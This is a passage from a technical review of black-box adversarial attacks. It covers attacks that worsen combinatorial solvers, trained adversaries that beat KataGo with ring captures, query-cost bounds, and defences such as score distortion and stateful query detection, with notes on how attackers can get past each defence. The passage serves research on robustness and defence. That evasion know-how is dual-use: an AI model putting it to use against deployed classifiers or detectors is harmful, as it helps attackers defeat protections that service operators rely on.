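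if c*′ ≤ c* and c′ > c, it follows that c′ − c*′ > c − c*.

The solver must have moved further from the best answer, even though nobody knows what that answer is. The permitted changes depend on the problem:

- In scheduling, some jobs have to wait for others to finish, and the attacker removes some of these requirements. Every old schedule remains valid.
- In routing, the distance from A to B may differ from the distance from B to A. The attacker halves the length of connections that the solver's route doesn't use, so no route gets longer.
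- In coverage, the solver picks a limited number of sets and tries to cover the most valuable elements. The attacker adds elements to sets that the solver hasn't picked, so every old choice covers at least as much as before.

Suppose a solver may pick two of the sets P = {1, 2, 3}, Q = {4, 5, 6} and R = {1, 4} to cover as many elements as possible. A greedy solver, which always takes the set that adds the most new elements, picks P and Q and covers all six. The attacker adds 2 and 5 to R, making it the largest set. The solver now takes R first and covers only five elements, whichever set it takes second. Its earlier answer, P and Q, still covers all six, which proves that the solver has failed.

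This rule guarantees less than Geisler and colleagues' changes, after which the exact correct answer is still known, but it needs only the solver's answers.

The researchers compared four attackers, which could make up to 20 changes in scheduling and routing and 10 in coverage:

- Random search tries many random series of changes and keeps the one that hurts the solver most.
- Beam search keeps several of the most harmful altered problems, tries random further changes to each, and again keeps the most harmful.
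- Simulated annealing makes one change at a time and sometimes accepts one that helps the solver, which lets it escape dead ends. It does this less often as the attack goes on.
- The reinforcement-learning attacker is a graph network that chooses an edge by picking its start node and then its end node. Its reward is the increase in the solver's cost. After training on 50 problems, it attacks new ones by proposing several changes at each step, running the solver on them and keeping the most harmful.

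The table shows how much worse each solver's answers became under the trained attacker, on the smallest problems of each type. The figures are the increase in total time or distance for scheduling and routing, and the loss of covered value for coverage.

| Problem | Solver | Worsening |
|---|---|---|
| Scheduling, 50 jobs | Shortest job first | 1.4% |
| Scheduling, 50 jobs | Critical path | 9.3% |
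| Scheduling, 50 jobs | Tetris | 14.2% |
| Routing, 20 cities | Nearest neighbour | 12.9% |
| Routing, 20 cities | Furthest insertion | 8.6% |
| Routing, 20 cities | MatNet (a neural network) | 0.6% |
| Routing, 20 cities | LKH3 | 0.1% |
| Coverage, 100 sets | CBC | 30.0% |
| Coverage, 100 sets | SCIP | 4.6% |
| Coverage, 100 sets | Greedy | 1.5% |
| Coverage, 100 sets | Gurobi | 1.1% |

Lu and colleagues call Tetris the most robust of the schedulers on problems of this size, because its schedules were still the shortest after the attack. But the attack also lengthened its schedules the most, so the ranking reflects how short they were to begin with. Removing 20 requirements at random lengthened them by 4.3% on average, so part of the increase didn't depend on choosing which requirements to remove. Ronald Graham described this kind of anomaly in the 1960s. With fewer restrictions, a scheduler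 may start one job earlier and so delay a more urgent one.

The routing figures probably understate the failures, because they count a failure only when a solver's route gets longer. Halving the lengths of random connections shortened LKH3's routes by 2.7%, so the changes often make better routes available. A solver whose route stays the same length may therefore have missed a shorter one.

### How time limits affect the results

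CBC, SCIP and Gurobi are exact solvers, which means that, given enough time, they find the best answer and prove that it is the best. Under Lu and colleagues' rule, an attack can't make the best answer worse, so no attack on an exact solver could succeed without a time limit. The losses in the table depend on a limit of half a second per problem.

Even before the attack, that limit was too short for CBC and SCIP, which both did worse than the simple greedy method. On some attacked problems, CBC found no valid answer in time, although picking no sets would have been valid. If the researchers scored these cases as zero, each one would lower the average over the 20 test problems by about 5%. On larger problems, with limits of 1 and 1.5 seconds, CBC still lost 28% and 27%.

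Gurobi, a leading commercial solver, never lost more than 1.5% in this test. The loss of over 20% reported for Gurobi in the paper's abstract comes from a harder coverage problem in the appendix, where the sets contain "black" elements, which have value, and "white" elements. The solver must pick sets that cover as much black value as possible without covering too many white elements. The attacker adds black elements to sets the solver hasn't picked. The next table compares Gurobi with a greedy method that picks the set with the most black value per white element.

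| Number of sets | Gurobi's time limit | Gurobi: before / after | Gurobi's loss | Greedy: before / after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 1 s | 18.89 / 14.27 | 24% | 18.00 / 17.14 |
| 60 | 2 s | 41.18 / 36.04 | 12% | 43.16 / 42.17 |
| 100 | 5 s | 49.33 / 43.49 | 12% | 51.39 / 50.56 |

The loss exceeds 20% only on the smallest problems. On the two larger sizes, the greedy method beat Gurobi even before the attack, so here too the time limit was stopping Gurobi early. The attack did slow Gurobi down, since without a time limit it took much longer on the attacked problems than on the originals. How much the solution quality falls therefore depends on the time limit.

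Timed runs also vary with how busy the computer is. Lu and colleagues adjusted the time limits by repeatedly timing a reference problem, which should remove most of this variation. But an attacker that keeps the worst of hundreds of timed runs will probably keep some that were slow by chance. Solving the final problems again, with both the same limit and a longer one, would show how much of the loss remains.

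*ROCO* (Lu, Li and colleagues, 2023), the version presented at the ICLR conference, still reports a loss of over 20% for Gurobi in its abstract, with the condition that it occurred "under the given time limit bound". Without that condition, a reader could easily take the figure to mean that Gurobi gives wrong answers to these problems.

More recent work tries to make the learned parts of solvers more robust. *RoME*, presented in 2025, predicts solutions to mixed-integer programs, the general type of problem that Gurobi solves. Its training perturbs the network's internal representation of each task. A perturbed representation need not correspond to any real problem, so this differs from training on the altered problems that an attacker finds.

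### Training an opponent for KataGo

In the board game Go, two players take turns placing stones to surround territory and capture each other's groups. KataGo, an open-source Go program, combines a neural network with a tree search. For any position, the network gives a probability for each next move and an estimate of who will win. The search uses both to decide which continuations to explore. The number of positions KataGo explores per move is called its visits, and it plays better with more of them.

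Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained a second program to beat KataGo. Such an attack produces a policy, a rule for choosing moves in any position, rather than a single altered input. The adversary could make only legal moves, and it had score access to KataGo's network for any position.

The training, which the researchers call victim-play, works like this:

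1. Start with a randomly initialized network for the adversary.
2. Play many games against a fixed copy of KataGo.
3. Choose the adversary's moves with a tree search that predicts KataGo's replies by querying KataGo's own network. An ordinary search would use the adversary's network for both sides.
4. Train the adversary only on its own turns, so that it learns to exploit KataGo and not to imitate it.
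5. Once the adversary wins often enough, switch to a stronger opponent. This means later versions from KataGo's published training history, and then more visits.

The last step is needed because a random player loses almost every game against full-strength KataGo. If every game ends the same way, the results don't show which moves were better, much as a flat margin gives an image attack no direction. The network can still learn to make its other predictions from games it loses, such as which player will own each point on the board.

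The first adversary took 20.4 GPU-days to train on Nvidia V100 processors. It won 99.9% of its games against KataGo playing without search by tricking KataGo into passing too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead on points. Wang and colleagues then added a rule that stopped KataGo from passing while a pass could still affect the result. The adversary lost all 1,000 games against this version.

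Attacking the patched program produced a much more serious exploit. The new adversary gets KataGo to form a large ring of connected stones, then captures the whole ring. KataGo's estimated chance of winning typically stays above 99% for most of the game, and often does not fall until one move before the capture. With 4,096 visits per move, which the researchers estimate is enough to play much better than the best humans, KataGo lost 97.3% of its games. In tests of 50 games each, it lost 82% with a million visits per move and 72% with ten million. At ten million visits, each move takes over an hour on high-end consumer hardware.

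The adversary beats KataGo but is a poor Go player, losing to amateurs, whom KataGo beats. Wang and colleagues use this to distinguish an exploit from ordinary skill. They also track how much training the adversary needs, because anyone could beat KataGo about half the time by training an equally good program for as long. The second adversary took 2,223 GPU-days to train, which they estimate is 14% of KataGo's own training. The share is 10% in a later estimate that uses a higher figure for KataGo.

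The trained policy transferred poorly, winning only 6.1% of games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, two other superhuman programs. But its search still used KataGo's network to predict replies, so it kept predicting the wrong moves. A Go expert on the team learned the attack from the game records and used it without a computer's help. He won more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot and also beat Leela Zero, so the programs evidently share the weakness.

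### New defences and new adversaries

From December 2022, KataGo's developer started 0.08% of the program's training games from positions where a ring attack was under way. By May 2023, the original adversary won none of 50 games against KataGo with 32 visits. Wang and colleagues then trained the adversary for another 1,155 GPU-days against the new versions, and it won 47% of games against KataGo with 4,096 visits. The retrained adversary still used a ring, but built it slightly differently.

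*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean et al., 2024) tested this defence after more training, along with two others. One alternated between training an adversary and training KataGo to resist it, for nine rounds. The other replaced KataGo's convolutional network with a vision transformer. Researchers had suspected that convolutional networks fail to recognise large rings because each layer combines information from neighbouring points. A transformer can relate distant points directly.

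The table gives the results for adversaries trained against each version. The last column includes the training of any earlier adversary that the attack started from.

| Target | Target's visits per move | Adversary's win rate | Adversary's training, as a share of the target's |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, June 2022, undefended | 4,096 | 97% | 10% |
| KataGo, December 2023, trained on ring positions | 4,096 | 65% | 13% |
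| KataGo, May 2024, trained on ring positions | 4,096 | 75% | 9% |
| KataGo, May 2024, trained on ring positions | 65,536 | 56% | 9% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 4,096 | 59% | 26% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 65,536 | 42% | 26% |
| Vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% | 467% |

None of the defences stopped the attacks, although most lowered the attacker's win rate. In the alternating rounds, each new version of KataGo quickly learned to beat the latest adversary in over 95% of games at 256 visits. The next adversary then usually found a different ring. These rings look only slightly different to a human player, and amateurs can defend against all of them, but what KataGo learned about one didn't generalize to the next. The training also seems to have made KataGo weaker at ordinary Go. The undefended starting version won 66% of its games against the final one when both used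 4,096 visits.

The 467% figure for the vision transformer is a misleading measure of how hard it is to attack. The researchers trained the transformer for only 563 GPU-days, and the figure includes 2,223 GPU-days of earlier training for the adversary they started from. Training that adversary further against the transformer took about 409 GPU-days, less than it took to train the transformer itself.

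An adversary trained from an earlier checkpoint found a weakness unrelated to rings. It gets KataGo to give away two stones needlessly in a position where the rule against repeating a position stops KataGo from recapturing. With only 512 visits, the December 2023 version lost 91% of its games to this attack. The attack was much less effective when KataGo searched more.

Ju, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*, report better results for a network that mixes convolutional and transformer layers, which reduced the attack's estimated success rate from 70.44% to 23.91%. However, they measured this on 24 games from Wang and colleagues, not against an adversary trained to beat the new network. KataGo's own defence had also worked well against the old adversary.

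In 2026, KataGo's developers released a stronger network based on transformers, according to *Transformers are here better analysis for everyone*, an announcement by AI Sensei, a company that sells Go analysis. The experiments by Tseng and colleagues give no reason to assume that the new architecture removes the weakness, and a proper test would require training a new adversary against the new network.

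### Paying per target or paying in advance

Yang and Long's attack starts from scratch for each node, so the search for one node doesn't help with the next. At 100 iterations, each target takes about 300 queries and 22 seconds, which suits an attacker with a few targets. A trained attacker requires far more work before its first success, but can apply what it has learned to many targets.

Trained attacks on graphs date back at least to RL-S2V, which Dai and colleagues published in 2018. It used reinforcement learning to decide how to alter a graph, and its queries returned only the predicted class. Yang and Long said they did not compare their attack with RL-S2V because the two have different access to the target model.

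The solver experiments allow a more direct comparison, because simulated annealing and the trained attacker faced the same problems. For each coverage problem, the trained attacker's settings allow about 360 solver runs, while annealing's allow up to 2,200. The trained attacker still did more damage. It reduced CBC's covered value by 30%, compared with 25% for annealing, and Gurobi's by 24% on the smallest black-and-white problems, compared with 19%. In scheduling, the losses were nearly equal, at 14.2% and 14.0% for Tetris. The 360 runs exclude training, which takes many more and which Lu and colleagues repeated for each solver, so annealing would need fewer runs in total for a handful of problems.

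Searching from scratch in every game of Go would be much harder. The adversary has to prepare the ring over many moves, during which KataGo's estimate of the winner gives little sign of progress. Wang and colleagues also found that giving their adversary more than 600 visits per move didn't help, so most of its ability to exploit KataGo must be in the trained network. They mention an attack by Lan and colleagues that does search position by position, adding two stones to the board to make KataGo play badly with fewer than 50 visits. But a real opponent can't choose KataGo's moves, and Wang and colleagues point out that anyone who could would have easier ways to win.

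Once one adversary has been trained, later ones can take much less compute. The adversary that beat the May 2024 version of KataGo took 3,671 GPU-days to train, but 3,378 of those came from training an adversary for an earlier version. The additional 293 GPU-days were less than 1% of the compute used to train KataGo.

Attack settings don't always transfer well between defences. *Robust Policy Optimization via Adversarial Importance Sampling* (2026) tested six defences for agents trained by reinforcement learning, using 432 learned attackers, each with different training settings. The settings that produced the strongest 5% of attackers against one defence had little overlap with the best settings against another. An evaluator who reuses settings tuned on one defence may therefore overestimate the robustness of another. Tuning separately for each defence multiplies the initial work.

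Some searches for weaknesses in game-playing agents need no training. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) describes MADRID, which uses quality-diversity search, an evolutionary method that keeps the best example of each of many kinds. The thesis presents it as a fast alternative to computationally intensive attacks like the one on KataGo. However, MADRID looks for settings in which an agent plays badly, while KataGo's adversary must also steer an ordinary game into such a position.

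## What does working without the gradient cost, and can a defender raise that cost?

An attacker without a gradient needs more queries. In the worst case, the number of queries grows in proportion to d, the number of input values, although many attacks on real models need far fewer. Some defenders try to raise that number by distorting the scores, and others try to detect attacks from the stream of queries.

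### Up to d times as many steps

*Random gradient-free minimization of convex functions* (Nesterov, 2011) compares methods that follow the gradient with methods that measure the slope in one random direction at a time. On convex functions, where every local minimum is also a global minimum, the random methods usually need at most d times as many steps, where d is the number of variables. Nesterov and Spokoiny give the same bound in the 2017 journal version.

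The factor d comes from the noise in a one-direction estimate. Let f be the margin, g its gradient at the current point, and L the most that the gradient can change per unit of distance. A step h then changes f by at most g·h + (L/2)|h|².

1. A gradient method takes the step −η·g. This lowers f by at least η|g|² − (L/2)·η²|g|². The best step size is η = 1/L, which guarantees a fall of |g|²/(2L).
2. A derivative-free method takes the step −η·(g·u)u, where u is a random normal vector. On average, this points along −g, but its squared length averages η²(d + 2)|g|².
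3. The average fall is therefore at least η|g|² − (L/2)·η²(d + 2)|g|². The best η is now 1/(L(d + 2)), which guarantees a fall of |g|²/(2L(d + 2)).

Noise in the gradient estimate forces the attacker to take shorter steps, each guaranteed to make only 1/(d + 2) as much progress as a step using the true gradient, where d is the number of input values. A CIFAR-10 photograph has 3,072 values, so the attacker needs 3,074 times as many steps for the same guarantee.

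Duchi, Jordan and colleagues (2013), in *Optimal rates for zero-order convex optimization*, proved that no derivative-free method can avoid this factor on every convex function. On the noisy problems they studied, the error of a gradient method after k steps shrinks in proportion to 1/√k. For the best derivative-free methods it shrinks in proportion to √(d/k), so they need d times as many steps to reach the same error. The result also covers convex functions with kinks, for which Nesterov's bound had been about d² when the method used only function values.

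These rates apply when the method can evaluate two points under the same random conditions. If the conditions change after every query, the noise no longer cancels when the method subtracts one value from the other. Some defences draw fresh noise for each query to prevent this cancellation.

Choosing better directions saves some queries. *A Proximal Stochastic Variance Reduced Zeroth-order Algorithm using Structured Finite-Differences* (Rando, Traoré and colleagues, 2025) uses directions at right angles to each other, so that no two measure the same thing. For a linear function of 3,072 inputs, 1,536 such directions give an estimate whose cosine similarity to the true gradient is 0.71, compared with 0.58 for independent random directions. With only 50 directions, both give about 0.13. The bound proved in the paper still grows in proportion to d.

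### Kinks are allowed, but jumps are not

Neural networks are neither convex nor smooth, so query bounds for them give weaker guarantees. They typically limit the number of queries needed to find a (δ, ε)-stationary point, which is a point where some weighted average of the gradients within distance δ has length at most ε. Averaging allows the definition to include kinks such as the bottom of a V-shaped valley, where the slope jumps from −1 to +1 without ever being small, but the two slopes average to zero.

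Kornowski and Shamir (2023), in *An Algorithm with Optimal Dimension-Dependence for Zero-Order Nonsmooth Nonconvex Stochastic Optimization*, proved that a number of queries proportional to d/(δ·ε³) is enough, where d is the number of inputs. Doubling d doubles the queries needed, and halving ε multiplies them by eight. Earlier bounds grew with d^1.5, which means 55 times as many queries for a CIFAR-10 photograph, all else being equal.

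Those earlier methods smoothed the function and then treated it like any other smooth function. The gradient of the smoothed function can change at a rate proportional to √d, and the variance of each gradient estimate is proportional to d. Multiplying the two gave d^1.5. Kornowski and Shamir instead used a method designed for functions with kinks, where the number of steps needed depends on how steep the function is. Smoothing doesn't make a function steeper, so the extra √d disappears.

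An attack must also stay inside the perturbation set. In October 2026, Buzaglo and Kornowski extended the d/(δ·ε³) bound, up to logarithmic factors, to any convex set of allowed points, including the usual L∞ and L2 sets (*Optimal Algorithms for Nonsmooth Nonconvex Stochastic Optimization with Constraints*). They mention adversarial attacks as an application.

The limit on the perturbation can still slow an attack that uses random directions. Without a limit, the gradient and the noise in its estimate both shrink to zero near a smooth minimum. In the original worked example, the lowest margin is at a corner of the square, where the gradient is still (2, −1), so the estimates stay noisy. *Query-Efficient Zeroth-Order Algorithms for Nonconvex Constrained Optimization* (Jin, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) avoids this by measuring the inputs in a random block one at a time. On a smooth function,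 the error of those measurements depends on the probe size, not the length of the gradient.

All the bounds for functions with kinks assume that the function is Lipschitz, which limits its steepness and rules out jumps. The rounded worked example violates this assumption because its margin drops by 0.25 at the rounding threshold, however short the step. Decision trees and expert routing also have jumps. *Revisiting Randomized Smoothing* (2025) relaxes the assumption by letting the limit on steepness vary from place to place, but its functions are still continuous.

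If a ramp of width w replaced the jump, its slope would be 0.25/w. Kornowski and Shamir's bound grows with the square of the steepest slope, so making the ramp ten times narrower would multiply the bound by 100. The bound therefore becomes useless as the ramp approaches a true jump.

Even where the bounds apply, a stationary point may not be an adversarial example. In the rounded example, the gradient is zero everywhere within 0.07 of the original input, so the original input is already a stationary point for δ = 0.07. A method could satisfy the definition by returning it unchanged.

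### Why attacks often need fewer queries

The calculation for smooth functions assumed that f could curve equally sharply in all d directions. If instead the matrix H describes its curvature, with no negative curvatures and a largest curvature of L, the factor d + 2 becomes κ + 2, where κ is the sum of the curvatures divided by L. If ten directions have a curvature of 1 and the other 3,062 have a curvature of 0.001, κ is about 13, and the attacker needs about 15 times as many steps as a gradient method instead of 3,074 times as many.

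*Learning Dynamics of Zeroth-Order Optimization* (2026) calls κ the effective rank and derives a bound that depends on d only if κ does. *Zeroth-order Optimization with Weak Dimension Dependency* (2023) uses a similar measure, the effective dimension, and observes that curvatures often fall off very quickly in practice.

The best evidence for this comes from training. *Elucidating Subspace Perturbation in Zeroth-Order Optimization* (2025) cites many studies in which a network's loss curved strongly in only a few directions, which would explain why derivative-free methods can fine-tune language models with billions of weights. But those studies measured curvature with respect to the weights, and an attack depends on curvature with respect to the input, which may be different.

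Attackers also have an easier task than the theory assumes, because they can stop as soon as the margin is negative, even if the gradient is still large. The median NES attack on Inception-v3 took 11,550 queries, fewer than one for every 20 input values. Square Attack needed even fewer because it relies on neighbouring pixels having similar effects, whereas the lower bounds apply to methods that must work on every function of a given type.

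### Queries, computing time and money

An attacker with full access can usually compute the gradient with a small multiple of the computation needed to evaluate the function. Nesterov puts that multiple at no more than four, while *An Accelerated Directional Derivative Method for Smooth Stochastic Convex Optimization* (2018) puts the extra computation at no more than five times that of the function. Estimating the gradient with one-sided differences takes d + 1 evaluations for a model with d inputs, so on computation alone it is competitive only for models with a few inputs.

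Some attacks succeed without estimating a full gradient. Square Attack fooled an undefended ResNet-50 in an average of 73 forward passes, whereas sixty PGD steps could take as much computation as 240 by Nesterov's figure. But PGD can also stop early, so an attacker who already has a working gradient would gain little by switching to such an attack.

Derivative-free attacks are more attractive when the backward pass is difficult to build or takes a lot of computation or memory. Backpropagation through a long simulation, such as a diffusion purifier, may need too much memory. Forward differentiation avoids this by computing the exact slope in one direction, using about as much memory as the function itself. It needs no probe size, but each run gives only one slope, so the factor d applies again. Nesterov gives two other reasons to avoid derivatives: some old software returns only function values,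 and programmers' time can cost more than the computer's.

Derivative-free attacks are also attractive when the forward pass is very fast. A small decision tree needs only a few comparisons per prediction, so thousands of queries take little time. OTAD, by contrast, takes 1.96 seconds per CIFAR-10 image, so 2,000 queries would take 65 minutes.

An attacker with many processors can save time by running queries in parallel. With n random directions per step, the calculation for smooth functions gives (n + d + 1)/n times as many steps as a gradient method. With 3,072 directions on a CIFAR-10 image, the attack takes about twice as many steps as a gradient method and about twice as many total queries as it would with one direction per step. Kornowski and Shamir show that a similar tradeoff is possible for functions with kinks.

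An attacker querying a web service pays for each query and waits for the answer. Suppose the service charges $1 per 1,000 queries and answers each in 0.1 seconds, and the attacker sends one query at a time. The attacks from earlier sections would require the following money and time per image.

| Attack | Goal | Queries | Time | Price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPAttack on ResNet-50 | any wrong class | 39 (median) | 4 seconds | $0.04 |
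| Square Attack on Inception-v3 | a chosen class | 4,584 (mean) | 8 minutes | $4.58 |
| NES on Inception-v3 | a chosen class | 11,550 (median) | 19 minutes | $11.55 |
| Boundary Attack on ResNet-50 | any wrong class | 1.2 million | 33 hours | $1,200 |

These prices would deter few attackers who use recent methods. A larger risk for them is that the service detects that they are sending thousands of nearly identical images.

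### Random answers

A defender can add random noise to the scores, which reduced ZOO's success rate to as low as 0% in tests by Park and colleagues. ZOO is vulnerable because its probes are so small that even slight noise overwhelms its slope estimates. Probes 100 times as large would reduce the error from noise a hundredfold without extra queries, although they would average the slope over a wider interval. Achieving the same reduction by averaging repeated queries would take 10,000 repetitions of each query.

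Stronger noise would hinder larger probes too, but it also changes some predictions. If the top two probabilities each receive independent noise with a standard deviation of 0.05, they swap places about 8% of the time when they differ by 0.1 and 44% of the time when they differ by 0.01.

Adding noise to the input has a similar effect, because the model then scores a slightly different image each time. The attacker can't tell whether the attack or the noise changed the score.

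Random logit scaling multiplies the model's raw scores, or logits, by a random positive number before converting them to probabilities. The order of the classes stays the same, so the label never changes, but the confidence varies from one query to the next. Suppose a model with two classes has logits that differ by 4. If the scale is 0.5, the difference between the probabilities is 0.76, and if the scale is 5, it is almost exactly 1. If the first query in a random search gets a scale of 0.5, the search will record 0.76 as its best result. It may then reject real improvements because they came with a larger scale.

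With three or more classes, an attacker who knows about the scaling can cancel it by dividing one difference in log-probabilities by another. Each difference equals the scale times the corresponding difference in logits, so the division removes the scale. The attack can then minimize a ratio that has the same sign as the margin. If a large scale has rounded the smaller probabilities to zero, the attacker can repeat the query until a smaller scale comes up.

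### Misleading answers

Averaging doesn't help an attacker if the scores are wrong in the same way every time. The Gradient Confusion Defense, which Javeri, Hezareh and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion*, introduced in October, tries to return scores that point the attacker in the wrong direction. It leaves the model unchanged and processes each answer as follows:

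1. Run the model and record the true probabilities.
2. Compute a, the gradient of the margin with respect to the logits, and J, the matrix of derivatives of the logits with respect to the input. The true input gradient is then J·a.
3. Compute −JᵀJ·a. If the returned margin had this gradient with respect to the logits, its input gradient would point away from the true one.
4. Search for probabilities whose margin has a gradient as well aligned with that target as possible, while changing the true probabilities by a total of at most 0.5.
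5. Rescale the result to add up to 1, and restore the original top class if it has changed.

The defence needs the model's derivatives, so it can't protect a decision tree or a model that rounds its inputs unless the defender finds a differentiable stand-in. Javeri and colleagues report that the defence adds about 15% to the time per prediction.

The tests used a ResNet-18 for CIFAR-10, with 1,000 images and at most 1,000 queries per image. The first three attacks in the table had an L∞ limit of 0.05, and BruSLeAttack could change only a small number of pixels. AAA, an earlier defence, makes the returned loss a wavy function of the true loss, so the returned loss often rises when the true loss falls.

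| Defence | Accuracy lost | Square Attack: success | Square Attack: mean queries | Bandit: success | SignHunter: success | BruSLeAttack: success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 99.4% | 112 | 98.0% | 99.0% | 79.8% |
| Input noise | 1% | 80.5% | 179 | 41.5% | 66.5% | 82.9% |
| Output noise | 0.6% | 64.1% | 114 | 47.7% | 38.8% | 68.6% |
| Random logit scaling | 0% | 47.3% | 91 | 25.1% | 21.1% | 51.8% |
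| AAA | 0.1% | 43.4% | 82 | 38.1% | 32.1% | 66.8% |
| Gradient confusion | 0% | 30.7% | 11 | 28.1% | 14.5% | 38.6% |

Gradient confusion gave the lowest success rate for every attack except the bandit attack, where random logit scaling did slightly better. It did worse than AAA on a vision transformer for ImageNet, where Square Attack succeeded on 33.8% of images under gradient confusion and 26.7% under AAA.

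The defence can distort the scores even when it preserves the top class. On 1,000 ImageNet photographs, it changed each image's class probabilities by a total of 0.58 on average, about twice as much as AAA did. This is equivalent to moving 29 percentage points of probability from some classes to others. A user who acts only on predictions above 90% confidence could easily notice the difference.

### Does the defence raise the cost of an attack?

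The mean number of queries in the table includes only successful attacks. It fell from 112 to 11 under gradient confusion because the attacks that still succeeded were mostly on easy images, while the harder images that used up all 1,000 queries dropped out of the average. The lower mean therefore does not show that the defence made attacks easier.

Counting failed attacks, the attacker needs about 119 queries per success without the defence and 2,270 with it. An attacker who has many images and needs only a few successes can use fewer queries per success by giving up early on each image. Successful attacks took 11 queries on average, so at least 90% of them must have finished within 111. Stopping there would take at most about 300 queries per success. The defence is therefore much more useful for protecting one particular image than for preventing an attacker from finding some image that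 works.

The budget of 1,000 queries is also small, since researchers commonly allow Square Attack and the bandit attack 10,000. These results don't show how many more attacks would succeed with a larger budget.

The theory offers less support than Javeri and colleagues claim. Their theorem about gradient estimation gives an upper limit on the average gradient that remains after a given number of steps, and the defence makes this limit larger. A larger upper limit weakens the guarantee of the attacker's progress, but it doesn't prove that the attack takes longer.

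Their other theorem does set a minimum on how often a random search makes the wrong decision. For very small steps, this minimum is the angle between the true and the returned gradient, divided by 180 degrees. On ten CIFAR-10 images, the average angle was about 25 to 28 degrees, so the search would make a wrong decision about 15% of the time. On ten ImageNet photographs, many angles were near 50 degrees, which gives a rate of 28%. At either angle, a small step along the misleading direction still lowers the true margin.

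These angles seem too small to explain a fall in success from 99.4% to 30.7%, since NES attacks succeed with far less accurate directions. Square Attack takes large steps, so its results may depend more on how the defence changes scores over longer distances. The attacks may also need different settings for the altered scores. Javeri and colleagues acknowledge that the angles don't establish the cause of the defence's results.

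They also tried two adaptive versions of Square Attack on the vision transformer. One averaged ten answers to each query, and the other, called Pendulum, reversed direction when it stopped making progress.

| Defence | Averaging | Pendulum |
|---|---|---|
| AAA | 21.9% | 40.5% |
| Random logit scaling | 36.2% | 23.6% |
| Gradient confusion | 24.0% | 30.1% |

Javeri and colleagues take the higher figure in each row as the worst case, which puts gradient confusion ahead at 30.1%. But ordinary Square Attack had already succeeded on 33.8%, so neither adaptation helped. Averaging only used up the budget on repeated queries. With 33.8% as the worst case, gradient confusion's lead over random logit scaling shrinks to 2.4 percentage points, which could be due to chance.

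A more obvious adaptation is a label-only attack, which the defence can't affect because the defence never changes the label. On an undefended ResNet-50, with the same limit of 0.05 and the same 1,000 queries, RayS succeeded on 89.5% of ImageNet photographs and DPAttack on 97.5%. Javeri and colleagues defended the same type of network and reported success rates of 35.7% for the bandit attack and 20.2% for SignHunter. They didn't test label-only attacks, but RayS and DPAttack should succeed about as often on the defended network, apart from differences in the images and trained weights.

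A defence that changes only the scores offers limited protection. At best, it makes the scores useless to an attacker, who can still use the predicted labels. A service could get the same protection by returning no scores. Such a defence also has no effect on transfer attacks.

### Detecting an attack from its queries

A defender can also try to detect the attack. Most query attacks submit many slightly different copies of one image, which ordinary users seldom do, so stateful detection records past queries and looks for groups of near-copies. Blacklight, an established detector, stores short fingerprints of parts of each image and checks each new query's fingerprints against those from all accounts.

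Similar images are not always a sign of an attack. A security camera may submit thousands of pictures of the same car park. Lee, Fang and Chang (2026), in *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality*, reduce these false alarms by checking how the model's scores change over time. Their detector, from June 2026, works in two phases:

1. It rounds the pixel values coarsely, using secret random numbers, and compares randomly chosen sections of the image with sections of earlier queries. If enough sections match, it adds the query to a group of similar ones.
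2. Once a group has at least 15 queries, it takes the class predicted for the first one and lists that class's score for every query in order. If the scores depend on earlier scores more than chance would explain, it flags the group as an attack.

The second phase works because an attack uses each answer to choose later queries, so its scores tend to drift. Scores for pictures of an unchanging scene should vary without a pattern. The detector measures the dependence with the Ljung–Box statistic,

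Q = n(n + 2) · Σ r_k² / (n − k),

where n is the number of queries and r_k is the correlation between scores k queries apart. A large Q is unlikely if the scores are independent. The detector flags a group when the probability of such a large value is below 2.5%.

Lee and colleagues tested the detector on five attacks, including Square Attack, the Boundary Attack and HopSkipJump. For each test, they mixed the first 50 queries of an attack with 7,000 benign images, 2,000 of them from cameras. The table gives the average share of attack queries detected, followed by the false positive rate.

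| Detector | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Blacklight, recommended settings | 97% / 31% | 91% / 42% |
| Blacklight, tuned for this test | 67% / 0% | 54% / 0% |
| Two-phase detector | 100% / 0% | 100% / 6% |

The paper defines the false positive rate in two ways. If 6% is the share of innocent queries that the detector flags, it would wrongly flag about 420 of the 7,000. If 6% is the share of flagged queries that are innocent, it would wrongly flag only about three. The first error rate would be hard to accept in a busy service, where innocent queries vastly outnumber attacks.

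In a separate test, the two-phase detector flagged none of the sequences of successive camera pictures, while Blacklight flagged every sequence of very similar images. The two-phase detector might still flag a scene that changes steadily, such as a street at sunset, because the scene's scores could also drift. Lee and colleagues also tested OARS, an attack that adapts its queries to avoid detection. They report that the attack failed because escaping the first phase required such large changes.

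On average, the detector identified attacks within 20 queries on CIFAR-10 and 45 on ImageNet. This is early enough to stop the Boundary Attack and most targeted attacks, provided the service acts on the warning immediately. But DPAttack needed a median of 39 queries on ImageNet, so many of its attacks could finish before detection. The detector also can't flag an attack that ends before the group reaches 15 queries. The successful Square Attacks against gradient confusion took 11 queries on average, so many of them would escape this detector. A transfer attack may submit only its finished image, which leaves no sequence to detect.

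## What does a failed attack show about a model?

A failed attack shows only that one search found no adversarial example. In the rounded version of the worked example, PGD never leaves its starting point and finds no error, even though adversarial examples fill an eighth of the square. A successful attack proves that the model makes an error, which anyone can confirm by running the model on the altered input.

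A single error is weaker evidence that an attack worked when a model's answers vary randomly. Tramèr and colleagues tested a classifier built from generative networks on thousands of random changes to MNIST images, and its accuracy fell below 50%. The changes had little to do with the drop, because the classifier misclassified even an unaltered digit 5% to 10% of the time. An attacker could therefore get an error by submitting the same image repeatedly.

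### Adversarial risk

Uesato and colleagues use the term adversarial risk for what a robustness test tries to measure:

L = the average, over inputs x, of the highest loss anywhere in the perturbation set of x.

If the loss is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, L is the share of inputs whose perturbation set contains an error, so the model's accuracy under a perfect attack is 1 − L.

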